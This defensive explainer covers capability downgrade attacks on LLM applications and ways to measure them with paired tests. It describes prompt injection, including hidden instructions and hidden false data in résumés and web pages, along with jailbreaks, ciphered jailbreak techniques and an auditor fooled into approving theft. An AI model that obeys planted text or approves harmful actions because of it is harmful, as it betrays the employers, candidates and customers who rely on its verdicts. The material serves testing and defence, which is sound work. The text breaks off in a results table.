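# Capability downgrade attacks on LLM applications: how an application is made to fail at its own job, and how to test for it

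## What an LLM application is and how its function can be weakened

An LLM application is a product that uses a large language model (LLM), usually another company's, for a particular task. The model is trained on a very large body of text and produces text in response to text, so the same model can translate a letter, write code or mark an essay. A company that wants only the translations adds instructions and some software around the model and offers the result as a translator. Other companies build résumé screeners, contract readers and auditing tools in much the same way.

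An LLM application's core function is the task people use it for, stated precisely enough that someone can mark an answer right or wrong. A capability downgrade is a loss of performance on that function caused by an attacker's input or a flaw in the application's configuration. For example, a screener might pass an unfit candidate, or an auditing tool might mark a theft as legitimate. A downgrade is easy to miss because the application keeps running and answering in its usual tone, and its output may not break any of the underlying model's safety rules. It can start in any part of the application, so this section describes the parts first.

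### The parts of an application

An LLM application runs on a general language model, called the base model. Most developers rent the model from a supplier, and their software sends text to the supplier's servers and gets text back. Every request includes the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. A résumé screener's system prompt might describe the vacancy, list the requirements and ask for a verdict with reasons. Tools, which some platforms call plugins, let the application do more than produce text, such as search the web or look up an order in a database. A knowledge base holds reference documents the developer has uploaded. The software searches it for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the request. Some applications also keep a memory of earlier sessions.

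The rest of the text comes from people other than the developer. Suppose a recruiter uploads a résumé and asks whether the candidate fits. The software combines the system prompt, a passage on pay grades from the knowledge base, the recruiter's question and the text of the résumé, in that order, and sends them to the base model as a single input. The résumé is probably the longest part, and it comes from someone the firm has never met.

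*Beyond Jailbreak* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a study for the February 2026 NDSS security conference, describes two ways to build an LLM application. A developer can work independently, writing the software around a model that they run themselves or call from a supplier, and sometimes training the model further on examples of the task. This gives the developer full control over the application's logic and data but costs more. The other way is to fill in a form on a platform, which can draft the system prompt from a one-line description. The best-known applications built this way are custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people configure for one purpose. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* lists their components as instructions, example questions, uploaded files, built-in capabilities such as web search, and connections to outside services. A platform also supplies defaults, which the developer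 may never look at.

### Eliciting a function instead of writing it

In traditional software, developers write each function. A payroll program cannot translate a poem because nobody wrote the code for it, and strict input checks limit how users can reach the functions that do exist. The base model behind an LLM application can already translate poems and screen résumés, among many other things, so the developer has to draw out the wanted ability and shut off the rest. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a shift from "capability implementer" to "capability restrictor". In the slides for their conference talk, *Beyond Jailbreak* (2026), Zhang, Cui and colleagues describe the developer's core task as making the model do its intended tasks reliably while avoiding unintended behaviour.

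The screener's ability to screen comes from the base model, which the developer did not make and usually cannot inspect. There is no screening code to read, so the developer tests the application on cases to find out how well it works and whether it has become worse.

Zhang and colleagues call the abilities an application draws from its base model its capability space. The supplier's ethical constraints exclude some of what the base model can do, and the developer's own rules limit the rest to the tasks the application is for. They define a task as belonging to the capability space if the application has a nonzero chance of completing it with the developer's constraints in place. For every other task, the chance should go to zero and the application should answer that the request is out of bounds.

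Because performance only has to be above zero, a screener that judged one résumé in ten correctly would still have screening in its capability space. The concept therefore identifies which tasks an application will attempt, but a downgrade affects how well it does them. Zhang and colleagues describe a downgrade as a shift in the boundary, after which abnormal cases fall among the normal ones. That boundary separates right from wrong verdicts within a single task, so it is better kept distinct from the boundary between tasks the application will attempt and tasks it won't.

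Zhang and colleagues' leading example comes from Web3, meaning services built on blockchains, where a company's operators may be able to move customers' assets. According to them, some of these companies use an LLM application to audit the operators' actions. The auditor lets an action proceed if it finds it compliant, and raises an alert if it finds an anomaly, so that a person steps in. A malicious operator arranges a sequence of actions so that the auditor classes a harmful one as benign. No alert is raised, so nobody steps in, and the operator takes the users' funds. The attack doesn't trigger the base model's safety rules, because the output "compliant" is harmless in itself.

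Zhang and colleagues offer this as a scenario and name no company that lost money this way. The real incident they cite is from early 2025, when users got the translation feature of the social network Rednote to carry out tasks other than translation. That is a capability upgrade (harmless work outside the intended scope), and Rednote's translations did not necessarily get worse. The auditor example is therefore a good argument that a downgrade could be profitable, but it is not evidence of how often anyone has profited from one.

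### Planted text

An attacker who can only supply input relies on how that input reaches the base model. A conventional database program treats a customer's name as data and does not execute it unless a programmer has made a mistake. A language model's input has no separation that strong. The system prompt, the question and the résumé all arrive as text, and any of it may influence the answer. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, argued that LLM applications therefore blur the line between data and instructions. Suppliers mark off the parts and train their models to favour the developer's instructions, which makes confusion less common but does not rule it out.

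Prompt injection means placing text in a model's input to serve the attacker's aim instead of the application's task. The attacker may type the text directly or put it in a web page, email or file that an application later fetches for someone else. Greshake and colleagues introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for the second case.

A travel assistant might recommend cafés after reading their web pages. A café owner who adds text to the page for the assistant rather than for guests is attempting a prompt injection. If the text tells the assistant what to do, such as end its answer with a rhyme about coffee, the owner is using instruction injection. In data injection, the owner adds false information instead of commands, such as a claim in white text on a white background that the café has a garden. The assistant still compares cafés on the information it has, exactly as its developer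 wanted, but some of that information is false. A filter that looks for commands will find none. Data injection is close to ordinary false advertising, and it has a separate name mostly because the false text is hidden from people who check the page.

Greshake and colleagues describe prompt injections that steal data or spread from one mailbox to the next. Several of the other effects they list are downgrades, because they make the application fail at its own job. An attacker can get a search assistant to suppress certain sources, or a summariser to return an arbitrarily wrong summary of somebody else's document.

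### Who can cause a downgrade

An ordinary user of an LLM application can change only its input, and that is enough for an attack. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker with regular user access, who cannot alter the developer's constraints or reach the traffic between the application and the base model. Whether users have a reason to attack depends on the application. A translator's user gains nothing from a bad translation, but some users have a reason to weaken an application that judges them or their work, such as an auditor, grader or expense checker.

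The text an application reads may come from an outsider, in which case the user is the victim. Greshake and colleagues list the ways such text gets in: public web pages, which the outsider can push up the search rankings; emails that an assistant processes; code in public repositories; and passages that a user unknowingly copies from the attacker's site into the application. In 2023 tests on the Bing Chat sidebar of Microsoft's browser, they found that instructions on an open web page affected the answers even when the reader could not see them. The outsider usually sees neither the system prompt nor the answer, but can try the same text on many applications. A job applicant, for example, can send the same doctored résumé to fifty firms and needs it to work on only a few of their screeners.

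Suppliers can change everything beneath the system prompt, and they routinely do so without hostile intent. When a model is no longer available, OpenAI switches the GPTs that ran on it to a similar current one. It withdrew GPT-5.1 from both chats and GPTs on 11 March 2026, and OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gave 3 April as the last day on which business, enterprise and education customers could run their custom GPTs on GPT-4o. A developer who had tuned a system prompt for either model then had an application that ran on a different one.

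There is little evidence here on whether the new engine does the job worse. Zhang and colleagues found that the same written restrictions worked much less well on Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku than on Baidu's Wenxin. The result is about refusing out-of-scope requests, so it bears only indirectly on accuracy at the core function. In *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user reports that after the rollout of GPT-5.6, a custom GPT that had fetched data from an outside service no longer reused it on the user's next turn. This single, unconfirmed complaint illustrates the kind of fault to expect, in which the application still answers but omits one step of its job.

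The developer can also weaken an application by making mistakes when writing the system prompt, choosing the base model, filling the knowledge base or switching on tools. For example, a criterion may be vague, or the uploaded price list may be last year's. On AgentBuilder, a platform run by Baidu, Zhang and colleagues found a divorce-counselling application with a map plugin, a platform default that the developer had probably forgotten to remove. Of the 258 applications they found with the plugin, 117 had no use for it. The plugin may do little harm to divorce counselling, but a developer who overlooked it probably did not check the rest of the configuration carefully either.

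### Downgrade by input and downgrade by configuration

Users and outside authors can weaken an application through its input. This affects only the cases they choose, and the application handles all others as well as before. Suppliers and developers can weaken it through its configuration, and a fault there affects every user whose case depends on the faulty part. Zhang and colleagues use the term "capability downgrade" only for attacks through the input. Whoever runs an application has to consider both input and configuration, since the user gets the same wrong answer either way.

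How a failure can be detected depends on whether it affects one input or the application's work in general. Suppose a screener judges 1,000 résumés a month and one of them contains planted text. This changes the month's accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point, too little to notice in a monthly figure. Now suppose the supplier replaces the base model and the share of correct verdicts falls from 95 to 85 per cent. On 200 test résumés with known answers, the old application would get about 10 wrong and the new one about 30. The application's operator can detect this change by running such a reference task set at intervals. The set cannot detect the doctored résumé, because none of the test files contain planted text. Screening incoming documents for planted text may stop that résumé, but it cannot detect the change of model.

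Some attacks involve both input and configuration. Greshake and colleagues point out that an attacker can poison the files from which an application retrieves passages, or get an injection copied into its memory, where it persists between sessions. This text enters as input but then acts like configuration for every question that retrieves it. A reference task set will expose it only if one of the tasks retrieves it. Configuration faults can also affect only some inputs. For example, a system prompt that recognises only English-language degree titles will misjudge only foreign applicants, so a test set without foreign applicants won't reveal the fault.

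### The platforms in late 2026

Many developers now face a configuration change because two of the platforms in Zhang and colleagues' survey are changing form. In 2024 the researchers gathered data on 807,207 applications: 576,952 from OpenAI's GPTs store, 187,115 from ByteDance's Coze, 22,638 from AgentBuilder, and 20,502 from Poe, which offers only other companies' models.

OpenAI is closing down custom GPTs. Personal accounts can no longer create them, and most enterprise customers lost the ability to do so on 26 October 2026. The standard retirement date is 11 December 2026, but customers under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, and those with an approved deferral have until 11 February 2027. The successor is the plugin, which a user adds to an ordinary ChatGPT conversation. Info Data explained in *OpenAI manda in pensione i GPT personalizzati. Ecco cosa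 cambia* (2026) that a custom GPT kept prompt, knowledge, tools and integrations in one package, whereas a plugin separates them: the instructions become a reusable "skill", connected apps supply data and actions, and ChatGPT manages the model and the conversation. Developers will often have to rebuild their custom connections to outside services. In a notice to users, reported by enlinea.pe in *ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI warns that a migrated plugin may work differently from the original and recommends trying it on the tasks the GPT normally did. This is best done before the retirement date, while the original is still available for comparison.

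Coze still operates, but as a different product. ByteDance launched it as a chatbot builder for people who do not code. Version 3.0 turned it into a platform where teams work with several AI agents, according to the business magazine 财经杂志 in *字节跳动发布“豆包工作”，大厂AI办公竞争加剧* (2026). Its staff are joining the group behind Doubao, ByteDance's main assistant. The enterprise edition closes to new customers on 30 November 2026. Older packages end on 31 December 2026 and current enterprise packages on 31 December 2027, according to the technology site IT之家 in *字节旗下 AI 开发平台“扣子”：推进企业级服务产品整合升级*. The current form of AgentBuilder and Poe is less certain, so anyone who depends on an application there may want to ask the platform.

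The survey therefore describes a market as it was in 2024, and its counts per platform are out of date. Zhang and colleagues ran the paper's downgrade test on six small open models, not on the marketplace applications, so a store closing doesn't affect its results. But each new generation of base models makes it less certain that the measured rates still apply.

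## How a capability downgrade differs from a jailbreak

A jailbreak gets a model to produce what its safety rules forbid, such as instructions for a weapon. Suppliers train their models to refuse such requests and run filters to catch the ones that get through. These safeguards do little against a downgrade, because its output, such as a wrong verdict on a résumé, has no harmful content. Zhang and colleagues put downgrades, upgrades and jailbreaks into one formal scheme, which is a useful starting point, but their definition of a downgrade is too broad to use unchanged.

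### The three formal definitions

In the definitions, $M$ is the base model, $C$ is the set of constraints the developer has added, and $T$ is the set of tasks the application is for. A single task is $t_k$, and $i_k$ is an input. $P_M((i_k,t_k)\mid C)$ is the probability that the model completes the task under the constraints when it receives that input. $App(t_k)$ is what the application returns. The sign ∃ means "there exists" and ∀ means "for every".

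A capability downgrade is:

$$P_M((i_k,t_k)\mid C) > 0,\quad \exists\, i_k,\ t_k \in T \ \text{ and }\ App(t_k) \Rightarrow f$$

The formula means that the task is one of the application's own and that some input makes the output $f$. According to the surrounding text, the output is $r$ until the attacker finds an input that changes it to $f$. For the Web3 auditor, $t_k$ is the check on an operator's actions, $r$ is "anomaly" and $f$ is "compliant".

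A capability upgrade involves two applications of different types. $App_1$ has the task set $T_1$ and $App_2$ has $T_2$:

$$P^{App_1}_M((i_k,t_k)\mid C) > 0,\quad \exists\, i_k,\ t_k \in T_2 \ \text{ and }\ App_1(t_k) = App_2(t_k)$$

A translation application that writes a working program has done a coding assistant's job. Two runs of the same model often differ in wording, so the equals sign can't mean identical text. Zhang and colleagues had another language model judge whether the application had completed the task in their tests.

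The third definition is of what they call a capability jailbreak:

$$P^{App_1}_M((i_k,t_k)\mid C) > 0,\quad \exists\, i_k,\ \forall\, t_k \notin T_1$$

Here an attacker can get the application to do every task outside its scope, including those the base model's safety rules forbid. The formula, read strictly from left to right, requires a single input that works for every task, but the accompanying text requires only that each task has some input that works, which is more plausible.

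The counts that Zhang and colleagues publish follow neither version. Their rule for jailbreaks was too lenient, since they counted an application as jailbroken once it completed one malicious task, which gives 89.45% of the applications tested. Their rule for upgrades was too strict, since one task from another type satisfies the formula, but they counted only applications that did tasks from at least 15 categories. Anyone who quotes these shares should quote the counting rule too. The jailbreak rule is at least close to the ordinary meaning of the word, which requires only one forbidden output.

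### Why the definition of a downgrade needs a baseline

The formula counts any application with an error rate above zero as downgraded, even if nobody has attacked it and its configuration has no fault. Suppose a résumé screener reads 100 résumés from unfit candidates, with nothing planted in any of them, and passes four. Each of the four is an input $i_k$, the task is in $T$, and the output is a wrong verdict $f$, so the formula holds.

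The formula does not include the correct output $r$ or require $f$ to be wrong. Models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same résumé can pass on one run and fail on the next, and a change from $r$ to $f$ may have nothing to do with the input.

The definition needs a clean baseline and a cause. Let $q(x; C, M)$ be the share of runs in which the application answers input $x$ correctly, with constraints $C$ and base model $M$. Take a clean input $x$ and an altered version $x^*$ that has the same right answer. The alteration causes a downgrade if

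$$q(x^*; C, M) < q(x; C, M)$$

by more than chance would explain. For a fault in the configuration, the input stays the same and the configuration changes. Write $C'$ and $M'$ for the constraints and model with the fault, and $C$ and $M$ for those without it. There is a downgrade if, on average over a set of tasks,

$$q(x; C', M') < q(x; C, M)$$

Each comparison changes either the input or the configuration, so the tester knows which one caused a drop in accuracy. If the screener passes four of the 100 unfit résumés without planted text and 30 with it, the text has lowered its accuracy on those résumés by 26 percentage points. If it still passes only four, the text had no measurable effect, and the four are ordinary errors.

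The altered input must have the same right answer as the original, because some changes should change the verdict. For example, an applicant who earns a certificate and adds it to the résumé should be reassessed, but not one who claims an unearned certificate in invisible text.

Finding a baseline is harder when the fault, such as a vague criterion in the system prompt, has been there since launch, because there is no better past version to compare with. The developer can instead correct the prompt and run the same tasks again. If accuracy rises, the old wording was weakening the application. If no change of prompt, model or reference files helps, the task may be too hard for current models, in which case the failure is not a downgrade.

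Zhang and colleagues' experiment is sounder than their formula because it includes a baseline, which the formula lacks. They gave each model a clean and an altered version of the same task and compared the two outputs.

### Four differences in practice

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling*, distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections by their target. A jailbreak is meant to get past the safety behaviour the model learned in training, while a prompt injection is meant to override the developer's system prompt. Many downgrades therefore break the developer's rules, though a data injection leaves them intact. A downgrade caused by a supplier replacing the base model breaks no rules at all.

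Jailbreaks, like downgrades, can come from an application's configuration and don't always need an ingenious attacker. Zhang and colleagues found 17 applications, 13 on Coze and four on Poe, that carried out malicious tasks when asked in plain words. They suspected that the system prompts were responsible, and tests on their own applications confirmed that a rule against refusing requests can lead the base model to carry out tasks it would otherwise refuse.

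A reader can usually recognise a jailbreak from its output alone. Someone who finds instructions for making a bomb in a log doesn't need to know what the user typed. A downgrade typically produces output that the application also gives routinely when it is working properly, such as "suitable" or "compliant", so a reader needs to know the case and the right answer to see that it is wrong.

**Who is harmed.** A successful jailbreaker gets what they asked for, and the harm falls mainly on the people they use it against. A downgrade harms whoever relies on the answer. When a doctored résumé succeeds, the employer misses a better candidate, who loses the job. In the auditor example, the victims are customers who may not know the auditor exists. The supplier of the base model may never hear about these attacks, because its safety rules were not broken.

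Safety training and harmful-content filters don't assess whether a candidate meets the requirements of a vacancy, so they can miss an attack that makes a résumé screener misjudge one. They may still catch some planted text by its form, because, as Li and colleagues note, attackers can adapt many jailbreak techniques to other attacks. A filter trained to recognise commands to disregard earlier instructions might stop such a command in a résumé, but would probably miss a data injection. Safety measures could also help when the application's core function is safety, such as moderating forum posts. A downgraded moderator lets harmful posts through, and a second filter could recognise them.

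The table applies these questions to five invented cases.

| Case | Rule broken | Output | Who is harmed | Would safety measures notice? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in a résumé makes a screener pass an unfit applicant | The developer's | An ordinary verdict, but wrong | Employer and other applicants | Probably not | Downgrade |
| After a change of base model, a contract reader misses termination clauses | None | An ordinary summary with a gap | The client who relies on it | No | Downgrade |
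| A user gets a recipe assistant to explain how to make a poison, and its recipes stay as good as before | The supplier's, and the developer's limit on scope | Forbidden instructions | Possible victims of the poison | They should | Jailbreak |
| Text planted in a letter makes a translator return weapon instructions instead of the translation | The supplier's and the developer's | Forbidden instructions and no translation | The reader, and possible victims of the weapon | They should | Both |
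| A user gets a translator to write a program, and its translations stay as good as before | The developer's limit on scope | Harmless, useful code | The provider, who pays for the computing | No | Neither: an upgrade |

The planted letter is the case most likely to mislead someone reading an incident log. If a filter blocks the weapon instructions, the log records a success for the safeguards because the jailbreak failed. But the downgrade still succeeded, because the user didn't get a translation.

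Real incidents can be harder to classify. Li and colleagues mention a car dealership's chatbot that someone persuaded to sell vehicles for one dollar. The output breaks no safety rule, so this was not a jailbreak. Whether it was a downgrade depends on the chatbot's core function, so an operator who has written that down can classify the incident quickly. If the chatbot's job included quoting prices, it did that job badly. If it was only there to answer questions about cars, agreeing to a sale was outside its scope, and the incident is closer to an upgrade, though still harmful.

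### Where security catalogues put a downgrade

Security specialists commonly sort attacks by the property they damage: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data and results are correct), or availability (the service is there when people need it). A downgrade mostly damages integrity.

The closest official wording comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by NIST, the US standards agency. It defines an integrity violation as deliberate interference that forces a system to "misperform against its intended objectives" and to produce predictions that suit the adversary. That describes the doctored résumé almost exactly. The definition is for predictive AI, which classifies or estimates, whereas an LLM application runs on generative AI. But the taxonomy's index also lists direct and indirect prompt injection under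 integrity violations for generative AI, so the category applies to both.

The same index also lists prompt injection under availability and privacy, since attackers can use planted text for several purposes. An incident report that says "prompt injection" should therefore also name the effect. On its web page for the work by Vassilev and colleagues, NIST warns of an error on one page of this index, so anyone copying identifiers from it should check for a correction.

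In the same taxonomy, an availability breakdown disrupts other people's "timely and reliable access" to a service. Inputs that force refusals or long delays fall into this category. One wrong verdict does not, because the screener keeps working for everyone else. The boundary is less clear when text planted in a shared knowledge base spoils most of the answers. The application still responds, but no longer reliably, so it would be reasonable to record both kinds of damage.

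Jailbreaks have their own category, misuse, which Vassilev describes in conference slides as deliberately circumventing the technical restrictions that the owner of a generative system places on its use. A capability upgrade arguably fits there too, if a system prompt that limits the application's scope counts as a technical restriction.

This scheme excludes downgrades that nobody intended. Vassilev and colleagues set aside design and implementation flaws that cause failures without an adversary, and give inaccuracy as an example. Failures caused by a supplier's change of model or a developer's outdated price list are therefore a matter for quality control. If an organisation assigns all its AI failures to the security team, it could easily leave nobody responsible for these.

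*ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attack techniques that the non-profit MITRE still updates, is organised by what attackers do, and a downgrade can match several entries. The planted text is an "LLM Prompt Injection", and its effect probably best matches "Evade AI Model", which covers crafted data that prevents a model from correctly identifying what the data contains. MITRE's example is malware that gets past an AI-based detector, and an LLM auditor that overlooks a theft fails in the same way.

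The attacker in MITRE's *Erode AI Model Integrity* has a different aim, although the entry's name suggests a better match. The entry describes adversaries who degrade a model's performance so that its owners lose confidence over time and waste money on repairs and manual work. The malicious operator in the auditor example needs the owners to keep trusting the tool, because otherwise they would check his transactions by hand. The catalogue's description of "Impact", the attacker's final stage, is closer to this case because it includes business processes that can look fine but have been altered to benefit the adversary.

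MITRE also covers hostile changes to the configuration. An entry from July 2026, "Modify Prompt Construction Logic", concerns model files that contain templates and standing instructions alongside the model. An attacker who changes those can alter the output without touching the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The attacker could use this to weaken every answer from a model that a developer downloads and runs locally. Like the NIST taxonomy, MITRE's catalogue is about adversaries, so it leaves out accidental faults.

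### The jailbreak tax

Jailbreaks often make a model worse at the task the attacker wants done, a loss researchers call the jailbreak tax. They measure it as the share of accuracy lost. For example, a model that normally gets 80 out of 100 questions right but gets 60 right under a jailbreak has lost 25% of its accuracy. Papers on the subject also use the term "capability degradation", so they will appear in searches for downgrades.

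The most thorough measurement so far is by Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They took 28 jailbreaks, mostly from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards. Nineteen of these put the question in a cipher, for example by replacing letters with other symbols, and the other nine use methods such as role play or planted instructions. The researchers applied each jailbreak to harmless biology questions from five multiple-choice benchmarks and compared the scores with those on the plain questions. They tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score for each jailbreak, as a determined attacker would.

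They ran this on five Claude models. The weakest, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. The strongest, Opus 4.6, lost 7.7% when it could reason at length before answering. More capable models lost a smaller share of their accuracy, though the trend was less regular on two of the five benchmarks. Much of the difference comes from decoding. Opus 4.5 could read ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, and a model that cannot read a question is unlikely to answer it correctly. The loss also grew with the amount of text the jailbreak added. It was larger on questions that need reasoning (21.8% on the most demanding benchmark) than on those that mostly need recall (12.0% on the least demanding).

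Earlier results varied more. Zhu and colleagues report that Nikolić and colleagues found in 2025 that the tax ranged from almost nothing to over 90%, depending on the attack. The newer results are good evidence that the tax on multiple-choice questions shrinks as models become more capable, at least within one supplier's models, but weaker evidence about longer work. In a preliminary test on a task with several steps, some of the same jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%.

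A jailbreaker wants a correct answer but loses some accuracy by disguising the request, a loss known as the jailbreak tax. Somebody who downgrades an application wants the wrong answer, so the loss of accuracy is the purpose of the attack. The defender's interests are also reversed. A high jailbreak tax would reassure a supplier because it would make a jailbroken model less useful to criminals, though Zhu and colleagues warn suppliers not to count on it. Somebody who runs a screener has no such reason to welcome a loss of accuracy.

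The two measurements also concern different tasks. Zhu and colleagues measured whether a model can answer the attacker's question through an awkward wrapper. A paired test for a downgrade measures whether the model still answers the application's own question correctly after the attacker adds something meant to change the answer. A model might do very well on the first task and badly on the second, because it can read a planted instruction perfectly and then follow it.

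The falling tax is therefore no reason for a buyer to expect newer models to resist downgrades. Newer models may even be more vulnerable in one respect, because a planted instruction in cipher is probably harmless to a model that cannot decode it, and the stronger models can decode more. Zhu and colleagues did not test this.

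## Building paired tests that measure a downgrade

A paired test gives an application the same task twice, once with a clean input and once with an altered input that has the same right answer. The tester repeats this for many tasks. Choosing cases or counting results carelessly can make a downgrade look much larger or smaller than it is.

### From a core function to a set of pairs

The tester starts by writing a definition of the core function that settles whether an answer is right. For a résumé screener, this could be "Returns 'suitable' if the résumé shows all five requirements of the vacancy, and 'unsuitable' otherwise." "Helps recruiters find good candidates" is too vague, because two recruiters could disagree about whether the same résumé meets it. If the output is longer, the tester can list what a right answer must contain. For a contract reader, the list might be the notice period,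 the renewal date and every termination clause, and an answer that lacks any of them counts as wrong.

The tester should also decide which errors matter most. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from IMDA, Singapore's agency for digital industry and media, uses hiring as an example. One employer may care most about not missing deserving candidates, another about keeping underqualified ones out. An applicant who plants text in a résumé wants the verdict "suitable", so the text can cause an error only when the applicant is unfit. If 200 of 400 test résumés come from unfit applicants and the planted text gets 40 of those passed, the attack succeeds in 10% of all the pairs, but in 20% of the pairs where it could have worked.

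The clean cases should resemble the application's real work. Past cases are the best source, if the firm may lawfully use them and people who know the field supply the right answers. Two experts should mark each case separately, and the tester should drop any case they can't agree on. The tester should also check real documents for text that somebody has already planted in them. IMDA acknowledges that good test data is hard to get and suggests generating more from a small set of real examples. Generated résumés may be tidier than real ones, so results on real ones are worth reporting separately. The set should also include hard cases, some of which the application gets wrong.

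To measure the baseline, the tester runs the clean cases through the whole application, with the system prompt, knowledge base and tools that real users get, and counts the correct answers. The tester should also record the exact version of the base model. Because answers can change from run to run, IMDA recommends several runs, but accepts repeating only a representative subset of the cases.

The tester then makes an altered twin of each clean case, changing only one thing. If a twin has both invisible characters and a planted paragraph, the tester can't tell which of them caused a wrong answer. An expert should also mark the twin, without seeing the application's answer, to confirm that the right answer hasn't changed. If the added text makes a factual claim, the marking rule has to specify which parts of a document the application should believe. Otherwise, the tester may penalise the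 application for believing a certificate that any human reader would also have believed.

Testers should insert the alteration by the route an outsider would use, which for a screener is the uploaded file, not the recruiter's question. Software that converts a PDF to plain text may drop hidden text before it reaches the base model. The application then withstands that attack, but the tester has learned nothing about the model, and a later change of converter could remove the protection. Logging the text that reached the model is therefore worthwhile. IMDA makes a similar point about testing components as well as outputs, since a correct final answer can hide a fault in an earlier step.

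Finally, the tester runs the clean and altered inputs in random order over the same period. If all the clean cases ran on Monday and all the altered ones on Thursday, a base model change on Tuesday would look like an effect of the planted text. Every input needs a fresh session with an empty memory, or the clean résumé might affect how the application evaluates the altered copy.

### Comparing the answers

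Suppose a tester runs 400 pairs through a résumé screener. The screener gets 372 of the clean résumés right (93%) and 332 of the altered ones (83%). All figures in this example are invented. The table sorts the pairs by both results.

| | Altered version right | Altered version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean version right | 320 | 52 | 372 |
| Clean version wrong | 12 | 16 | 28 |
| Total | 332 | 68 | 400 |

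In 336 pairs the alteration made no difference to the mark. The drop in accuracy comes from the other 64. Write $n$ for the number of pairs, $b$ for those that turned wrong and $c$ for those that turned right. The drop is

$$d = \frac{b-c}{n} = \frac{52-12}{400} = 0.10$$

or 10 percentage points.

Another 400 résumés would have given a somewhat different figure. To estimate how different, score each pair 1 if it turned wrong, −1 if it turned right and 0 if the mark stayed the same. The average score is $d$. The average of the squared scores is 64/400, or 0.16, so the variance is $0.16 - 0.10^2 = 0.15$. The 95% interval is then

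$$0.10 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.15}{400}} = 0.10 \pm 0.038$$

The true drop is therefore probably between about 6.2 and 13.8 points. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated would widen the interval to about 4.5 points either way. Pairing helps because an unusually hard résumé is hard in both versions, so its difficulty largely cancels out.

McNemar's test, the standard one for paired right-or-wrong results, starts from the assumption that the alteration has no effect. Take a résumé that the screener judges correctly in a share $p$ of runs. The chance that it is right on one run and wrong on the next is $p(1-p)$, and the chance of the reverse is $(1-p)p$, which is the same. Under the assumption, then, the 64 changed pairs should behave like 64 coin tosses, with about 32 turning wrong and a standard deviation of 4. The screener turned 52 wrong, which is five standard deviations too many.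 McNemar's statistic is the square of that number:

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{40^2}{64} = 25$$

Chance alone gives a value above 3.84 in about one test in twenty, and a value of 25 or more in fewer than one in a million.

In 12 pairs, the verdict changed from wrong to right. Planted praise pushes the verdict towards "suitable", which corrects the error when the screener had wrongly rejected a fit applicant. These corrections are accidental, but they offset some of the damage in the total. Reporting fit and unfit applicants in separate tables prevents the corrections from hiding that damage.

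### Answers that change by chance

The downgrade rate is the share of pairs in which the application answers the clean input correctly and the altered one wrongly. In the example, it is 52 of 400 pairs, or 13%. Some of those 52 answers would have been wrong even if the input had not been altered.

To find out how many, the tester runs the 400 clean résumés again with nothing added. Suppose 14 answers that were right the first time are now wrong. By the argument about $p(1-p)$, roughly as many wrong answers should have become right, so suppose 14 did. Accuracy is then still 372 out of 400, even though 28 answers have changed.

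A tester who counted every changed answer in the main test would have reported that the planted text affected 64 résumés, or 16%, but 28 changes, or 7%, occur with no planted text at all. Counting only the 52 answers that turned wrong, or 13%, is better but still overstates the damage by about a third, because a plain rerun would produce about 14 of them. Subtracting those leaves 38, or 9.5% of the pairs. The net drop of 10 points is close to this figure because it already offsets chance changes in one direction against those in the other.

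The rerun also shows why hard cases belong in the test set. Suppose the tester had dropped the 28 résumés that the screener got wrong on the first run, on the grounds that only a correct answer can get worse. The clean score would then be 372 out of 372 and the altered score 320, a drop of 14 points. Even a rerun of the unaltered résumés would show a drop of nearly 4 points (14 of 372), because some first-run answers were right by luck, and the set has no wrong answers that could turn right to offset those that turn wrong. If a tester does want to start from correct answers, the fair comparison is between the altered run and the rerun, 320 against 358.

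Running the same résumé several times gives a better estimate of how often the application judges it correctly, which is useful for studying one suspicious document. But running 400 different résumés once in each version usually gives a better estimate of the average drop than running 100 résumés four times in each, because the 100 may be unrepresentative and repeating them won't correct that.

### How many pairs a test needs

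IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 test prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Those sizes are enough to catch gross failures but small for a paired comparison. If the pairs behaved as in the example, 50 of them would give an interval of about 10.7 points either way, so a real drop of 10 points could not be distinguished from no drop. With 200 pairs the margin is about 5.4 points, and a 2-point margin would take about 1,440 pairs. It makes sense to decide on the smallest drop that would matter before collecting cases. IMDA leaves acceptable levels to each organisation and notes that a medical diagnosis application needs more accuracy than one that handles general enquiries.

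These figures hold only if the pairs are independent. If the tester makes 400 pairs by altering the same 100 résumés in four ways, the results for one résumé will tend to rise and fall together, and the interval will be too narrow. Trying 20 alterations and reporting the worst is also misleading, because one of the 20 will probably look harmful by chance. The worst alteration needs a second test on new résumés before anyone relies on the figure.

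Even if an application passes all 400 pairs in a test, the downgrade rate for that kind of text could still be as high as about 0.75%, at 95% confidence. Detecting rare failures takes far more cases than most firms will collect. IMDA's guide gives roughly 10,000 as the number of prompts needed to detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence, but this is too low. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is about 63%, and 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000. An attacker can also try many wordings, and so isn't limited to the average case. A good score therefore applies to the alterations in the test and is weak evidence about wordings that nobody has tried.

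### The experiment on six open models

Zhang and colleagues built 2,790 pairs across 28 scenarios, about 100 per scenario. One scenario was résumé screening, in which added text made a model recommend an unqualified candidate. The researchers could not access commercial recruitment systems, so they simulated the task by giving it directly to language models. They chose six models that anyone can download, each with 6 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

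| Model | Cases counted as downgraded | Share of 2,790 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 668 | 23.94% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 707 | 25.34% |
| InternLM2.5-7B | 723 | 25.91% |
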